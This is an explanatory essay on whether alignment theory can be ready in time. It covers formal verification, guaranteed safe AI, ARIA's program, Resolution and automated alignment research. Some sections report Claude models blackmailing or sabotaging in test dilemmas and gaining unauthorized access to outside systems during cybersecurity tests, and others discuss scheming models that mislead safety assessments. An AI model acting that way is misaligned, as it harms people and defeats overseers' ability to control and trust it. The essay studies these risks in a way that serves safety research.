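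The size of network that researchers can verify depends heavily on what they want to prove. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an online overview with no named author or date, puts the limit at about a million neurons "in specialized cases", which is only a rough guide to what is possible in 2026. The properties proved are modest ones, such as local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input can't change the network's answer. A certificate for one photograph covers only images very close to it. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will never help someone build a weapon, and it isn't clear how to state such a property formally.

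Another option is to verify a program extracted from the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the learned algorithm into Python code, and researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The approach depends on the network containing an algorithm simple enough to extract, and researchers at the Alignment Research Center could not fully explain even a trained network with 432 parameters.

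### Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that computer science rules out guaranteed safety. They usually cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that if some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever take some forbidden action. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, takes the forbidden action if the checker returns "safe", and stops without doing anything if it returns "unsafe". The checker would be wrong about this program in both cases.

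However, the theorem allows proofs about particular programs, such as the proof that the small network's output never exceeds 2. It also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". If the self-referential program stops unless the answer is "safe", a cautious checker will answer "don't know" and the program will do no harm. The checker has therefore failed to certify a safe program. Every checker that never certifies an unsafe program must also fail to certify some safe ones, just as interval bounds do.

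Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, similarly argues in the discussion of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that developers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems to be easy to verify. Undecidability also requires programs that may run forever. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so in principle one could check it by trying every input, as with the 128 inputs of Mingard and colleagues' Boolean networks, but for larger networks this would take too long.

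*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a related result, that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. Here, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human capability. A variant of the self-referential program shows how the conflict can arise. The program asks the AI whether the program will run forever, and stops only if the AI answers yes. That answer would be false, so a safe AI can't give it, and the program does run forever. A person who trusts the AI can work this out and say so, but the AI can't. However, a system could fail at puzzles like this and still match people at everything useful, so the result has little bearing on practical safety.

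### Errors in the world model

A proof about real-world effects is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dickson points out that formal verification works by deduction from completely specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Even with the right rules, a proof would need accurate data about the initial conditions, which would be very hard to collect.

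Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Another commenter doubted that the theory and the engineering models connect well enough for a proof. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Engineers choose different approximations for each application and add large safety margins to cover what the approximations leave out.

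I think this is the stronger argument, even if Omohundro is right about the fundamental laws.

A proof needs a limit on the error each approximation introduces, which is the same separation of scales that Greenspan and colleagues hope to find in neural networks.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, then a specification proven for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Developers could therefore approve a system for a short period and verify it again before renewing the approval. However, the value of ε has to come from evidence rather than from a proof.

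Human behavior is too complex to predict, so the model can allow a set of possible behaviors, and the proof must then hold for all of them. Infra-Bayesian guarantees work in a similar way and also lead to excessive caution.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but a model inside a dangerous AI system is of little use to people who can't read or check it. Their most convincing reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

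Biology may be the hardest case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs of biological safety would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of human DNA and RNA does. The example of screening DNA orders would need a world model that includes this missing knowledge.

### Writing down what counts as harm

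Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to specify which effects are acceptable. A commenter on Dickson's post gives an example from software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that the program won't set off an unknown bug in a stranger's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests, the programmer would need a specification that covers every way the program could harm the rest of the world.

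Human values are even harder to specify, because "harm" has many disputed edge cases, and whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on obscure facts about the person who receives it. Developers can use a measurable substitute, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that, by Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't fully solve this, because even unlimited data often fit several different sets of preferences.

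A formal specification can be easier to write for the behavior of a whole system than for each part. For a car, it is much easier to define a collision than to define what it means for the software to recognize every object correctly. The specification can also be stricter than necessary, which guarantees safety but makes the system somewhat less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal.

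Narrow specifications are much more realistic, such as requiring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that AI hardware has a reliable remote off switch. Omohundro focuses on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, not on proving that a humanlike AI system will behave well. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

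### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A system that predicts harm could itself be misaligned and understate the danger of plans that serve its goals. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has worked on a design that is meant to prevent this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an AI system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. They call it disinterested because its training gives it no stake in what its predictions bring about. The design has three stages:

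1. Software labels every record in the training data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something that someone said. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person made this claim at a certain time. The predictor then has to explain why people say things, which should keep it from adopting their goals.
2. Training moves the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior for a fixed data set. The effects of publishing its predictions never influence its training.
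3. Before the system publishes a prediction, a guardrail asks the predictor how much publication would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the prediction.

Bengio and colleagues formalize disinterest as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the published prediction influences each step. A predictor with this symmetry can't pull the marker toward +5 from both sides, because any pull toward +5 comes with an equal pull toward −5. It could still pull the marker toward 0, which is its own mirror image. They point out this gap and acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to test from a system's behavior.

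The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too much even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, which here measures the distance from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases the share in any band. Then

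probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, for example, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof is only a few lines because the theorem assumes a finite C and then averages over the bands. The main question is whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues state that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could severely harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If each of these 10,000 mistakes independently had a 1% probability, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes, as with the two filters that missed the same requests. If one predictor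 in 1,000 consistently underestimated slow psychological harm, R could be as high as one in 1,000.

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm, so training could favor dangerous predictors only by accident. Since R describes random networks sorted by loss, C largely measures how far real training departs from Bayesian sampling. The evidence that the two match closely comes mainly from small classifiers. Singular learning theory also gives a reason to worry about R. As Bengio and colleagues recognize, dangerous predictors would be less rare if their errors lay along flat, high-volume directions of the loss landscape.

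A simpler result does not require C to be small. If training converges to the posterior, and the guardrail works well enough when the predictor is the posterior itself, then the system is safe in the limit. This result does not cover the period before convergence, and exact Bayesian inference is generally infeasible.

The guardrail also checks predictions one at a time, and small risks can add up. If each allowed prediction raised the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm) by just under 0.01, 1,000 predictions could together raise the log-odds by almost 10, turning a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume, or check separately, that the total risk stays acceptable.

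They leave out harm from honest mistakes, misuse by people, malicious inputs, interactions between several predictors, and agents built on a predictor. They set requirements for the software that labels the training data but don't provide an algorithm for it. "Safe" also means safe according to the posterior, so even an honest predictor will miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. This is Dickson's objection applied to a learned world model. Researchers could test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by searching for them among networks with similar losses. The search could refute the claim by turning up many of them, but it could not prove the claim if it found none.

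### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

Dalrymple set out to put guaranteed safe AI into practice as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

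In late 2025, ARIA canceled a funding round for a team that would have developed specialized AI for its Safeguarded AI program. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modeling and verification instead. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

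Nora Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and other systems, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic safety and another on verifying neural networks as closed, and one on certifying AI agents as still active.

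This goal is more achievable than the original, but it is also different. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, could protect a power grid from attacks by any AI system, but it wouldn't make the AI system behave better. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027. As AI does more of the work of finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will still need to understand and check.

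## Whether theory can be ready in time

ARIA changed its plans partly because general-purpose AI was improving faster than it had expected, and the same problem threatens all theoretical work on alignment. Some researchers expect superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, within a few years. If they are right, a theory that takes twenty years to mature would come too late to help align it.

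Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, is a bet that theory can be ready sooner. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which pioneered the use of singular learning theory (SLT) in alignment. They include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who heads Resolution's research, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on SLT for alignment. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the two organizations first spoke.

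### The argument for theory now

Resolution argues that AI companies' current methods are unlikely to justify confidence before someone trains a superintelligence. It calls most of these methods "essentially reactive" and says they work but give little insight into when they will fail. Long real-world projects are a particular concern because developers can't easily reproduce them in a test.

Resolution seeks principled reasons to expect that good behavior in testing will carry over to such situations. Some would come from a better scientific understanding of deep learning, and others from asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method makes unsafe behavior tolerably unlikely given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about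 training, rather than for actual neural networks, and then to bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions. This aim is modest compared with that of guaranteed safe AI. Like SLT's free energy formula, a proof about the limit also doesn't show how much data is enough.

The plan depends on AI systems doing much of the research, and Resolution argues that theory makes this easier because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and an experimental test accepts every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. The 10 good ideas then pass, but so do about 50 bad ones. If a theoretical check also accepts 5% of bad ideas, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, only two or three bad ideas pass both. The benefit is smaller if both checks rest on the same mistaken assumption, which is a real risk when the same people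 or AI models design them.

Resolution doesn't know of any single approach that is highly likely to work, and it acknowledges that all its bets could fail. It is considering areas including learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI work that people can't judge unaided). Five independent bets with a 10% chance each would have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. Resolution's bets aren't independent, though, because superintelligence might arrive too soon for any of them. Partial successes might also combine. For example, SLT might show when to intervene in training, while scalable oversight could determine what behavior to aim for. Resolution chose not to join an AI company partly because it wants to be free to publicize obstacles if those are all it finds.

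Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the launch. In *Import AI 461* (2026), he writes that today's surprising failures are roughly tolerable because companies have learned to monitor and fix them, but that monitoring and fixing won't be enough once AI systems build much of their successors.

### Objections to all the programs

Progress has been slow. SLT is more than twenty years old, and the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network was still largely unexplained in January 2026. Timaeus's methods have scaled much faster, from a 3-million-parameter language model in 2024 to the 9-billion-parameter reward model in 2026, though retraining that model didn't improve its overall accuracy. Resolution itself says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

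Most of the results also concern toy systems. Researchers can prove theorems about random weights or slot machines because these leave out much of what makes language models hard to analyze. Resolution expects its own theories and proofs to be toys too, and says that an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides. A critic might answer that a proof with false assumptions is worse than no proof if it makes developers overconfident.

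The connection to goals and deception is even weaker. Experimenters have used patterning only to steer networks between behaviors they already knew how to test for. UK AISI's research agenda lists as an open question whether the local learning coefficient could predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. It also includes the question of whether anyone can define a measurable sign that a model is concealing an objective, and UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this.

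Some of the research might also make AI more capable. Jesse Hoogland, another of Resolution's founders, argued in the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that "alignment techniques are capability techniques" with different data. For example, reinforcement learning makes models reason better about mathematics when it uses automatically checked answers, and behave more as people want when it uses human preferences. A theory of how data shape a network would therefore help with both alignment and capabilities. Kosoy gives work on deep learning theory a low priority partly for this reason. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking for dangerous uses.

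This objection is hard to reconcile with the previous ones, because a theory too weak to help align frontier models is unlikely to make them much more capable. The risk therefore grows only as the theory becomes useful. The demand for researchers is a more immediate concern. Resolution acknowledges that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that it may be competing with other new organizations to hire them.

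### Competition from alignment training

The strongest reason to doubt that alignment needs a deep theory is that developers have improved their models without one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. They then compared several sets of extra training data.

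| Extra training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with the same kind of reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | About 1% or less |

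The conversations about users' dilemmas were very different from the test, because the AI never had to act in them. Yet the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

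These improvements in behavior are much larger than any theory has produced, and Anthropic has used such methods on its released models. But Kutasov and colleagues repeatedly call their results surprising. They found the best data by trying many versions, and only then proposed that it works because it teaches ethical reasoning rather than just correct answers. That idea led them to try the documents about the constitution, but it can't predict how well a new data set will generalize. Training directly on cases like the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

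Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier successes, because Anthropic can sometimes find training that generalizes well but can't yet do so reliably.

Some failures have also reached real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. The testers had deliberately switched off safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do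 harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Neither the progress nor the failures are enough to predict what will happen with more capable systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged most language models to be "pretty well aligned" in late 2025 but remained very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025, posted under the screen name evhub).

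Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly at a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams have excellent access to frontier models, so their decisions are good evidence that complete understanding is far off. The decisions are weaker evidence against theory in general, since Anthropic's team still does basic research on generalization. The shift also supports Resolution's complaint that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

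### Testing the steam-engine comparison

Hoogland gives a fuller version of the steam-engine comparison that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use to defend theory. In 1817, a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich killed ten people. A committee of the UK Parliament investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and boilers made of wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also asked for long-term research. The deeper theory came 20 to 50 years later.

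By this account, practical measures came before theory. Hoogland gives modern equivalents, such as guardrails in place of safety valves and tests of dangerous capabilities in place of pressure tests, and AI companies already use these. If the history is a guide, improving such measures may be the best investment for the next few years. Thermodynamics also explained how to get more work out of fuel, so the comparison fits the worry that theory could advance AI capabilities too.

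Engineers could learn from boiler explosions because each one did only local damage. Learning this way would be a poor choice for a superintelligence if the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from. The comparison is therefore a good reason to want theory in advance, but it doesn't suggest that the theory will be ready in time. Researchers would have to work about seven times as fast to fit even two decades of theoretical progress into three years.

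### Cheap proofs and scarce definitions

AI has already made one part of theoretical research, solving open mathematical problems, much faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

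In October, OpenAI published papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success including failures was about eleven times that, or at most about $11,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model could prove general statements as well as refute them.

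Several problems in alignment theory are precise enough for AI to work on. One is a conjecture by researchers at the Alignment Research Center about how the error of their estimates grows with a random network's depth. Another is whether the samplers used to estimate the local learning coefficient converge for deep linear networks. GPT-6 Astra has already helped with one such problem by improving Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound. A theorist who used to spend a year on one proof may soon be able to request dozens from AI.

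But the AI model that improved the regret bound started from definitions that Kosoy and Pathak had already written down. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) argues that definitions can be the hard part. Bessis, a mathematician, describes a theorem that took only a few pages to prove, but it was difficult to sense that something like it should be true and to find concepts that made it easy to express. Bessis adds that mathematical research isn't always like this. Alignment theory often seems to be, though. The Alignment Research Center hasn't formally defined a "mechanistic" estimate, physicists have no agreed notion of scale for neural networks, and nobody has a formal definition of a model's goals that applies to real networks.

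Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. For one result about the Riemann zeta function, Leech and colleagues note that there is little room for error because the statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. Safety specifications need the same check, but no library contains a definition of honesty, and a proof can be valid even if it uses a bad definition.

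AI-generated proofs may still help researchers choose definitions. A researcher could propose a definition, ask an AI system whether the expected theorem follows, and get a proof or a counterexample within hours. This would rule out definitions that don't work mathematically, but it wouldn't show whether a definition captures what people care about.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, but expected some to follow if the relevant mathematicians came to understand the new ideas, unless people leave that understanding to AI as well. Doing so would be risky for alignment, since the theory is supposed to help people decide whether to trust AI.

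### Automating the research itself

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why faster research might not make AI safer. Two of its four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are now founders of Resolution. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, and people rely on an overall safety assessment before deploying each new model. The assessment estimates the probability that the model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective.

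The argument holds even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research because nobody can measure alignment directly by putting a dangerous model in charge of something important. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results show about alignment. If people's judgments are wrong in consistent ways, an AI system that learns from their approval will make the errors they are least likely to notice.

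Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 50% chance of scheming. Ten papers each report a result that an honest model would always produce and a scheming one would produce half the time. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, with a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and a scheming model would produce all of these results every time. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would hardly lower it. AI systems with the same parameters and training data are likely to share more of these assumptions than human researchers do, and they can also produce papers faster than anyone can review them.

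Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on eventual correction, because a wrong assessment could lead someone to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

The argument is persuasive about what could go wrong, but it doesn't establish how often it will. Some automated research already works by ordinary measures. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models by itself. It improved benchmark scores for all ten types of alignment failure it worked on, without making the models less capable. But raising a benchmark score is a fairly crisp task, while deciding what the score means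 for alignment is a fuzzy one. Kutasov and colleagues' misleading test is an example of how a researcher can succeed at the first task and fail at the second.

Theory reduces this problem only in part, because a computer can check a proof, but someone still has to judge whether a theorem about an idealized learner applies to a particular AI system. Resolution takes the warning seriously and isn't confident that automation will work in time. It plans to start with something closer to AI-assisted programming, in which people and AI systems take turns developing a project, and to rely on experienced researchers to choose directions.

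Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to prepare AI systems for fuzzy research. Developers could use scalable oversight to break a hard judgment into easier ones, but existing methods don't properly combine answers whose errors are correlated. Developers could also train AI systems on related tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. To trust that it does, developers would need a reliable way to predict generalization, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest learning theory as one place to look for it. Developers may therefore need much of the theory before they can safely leave the rest to AI.
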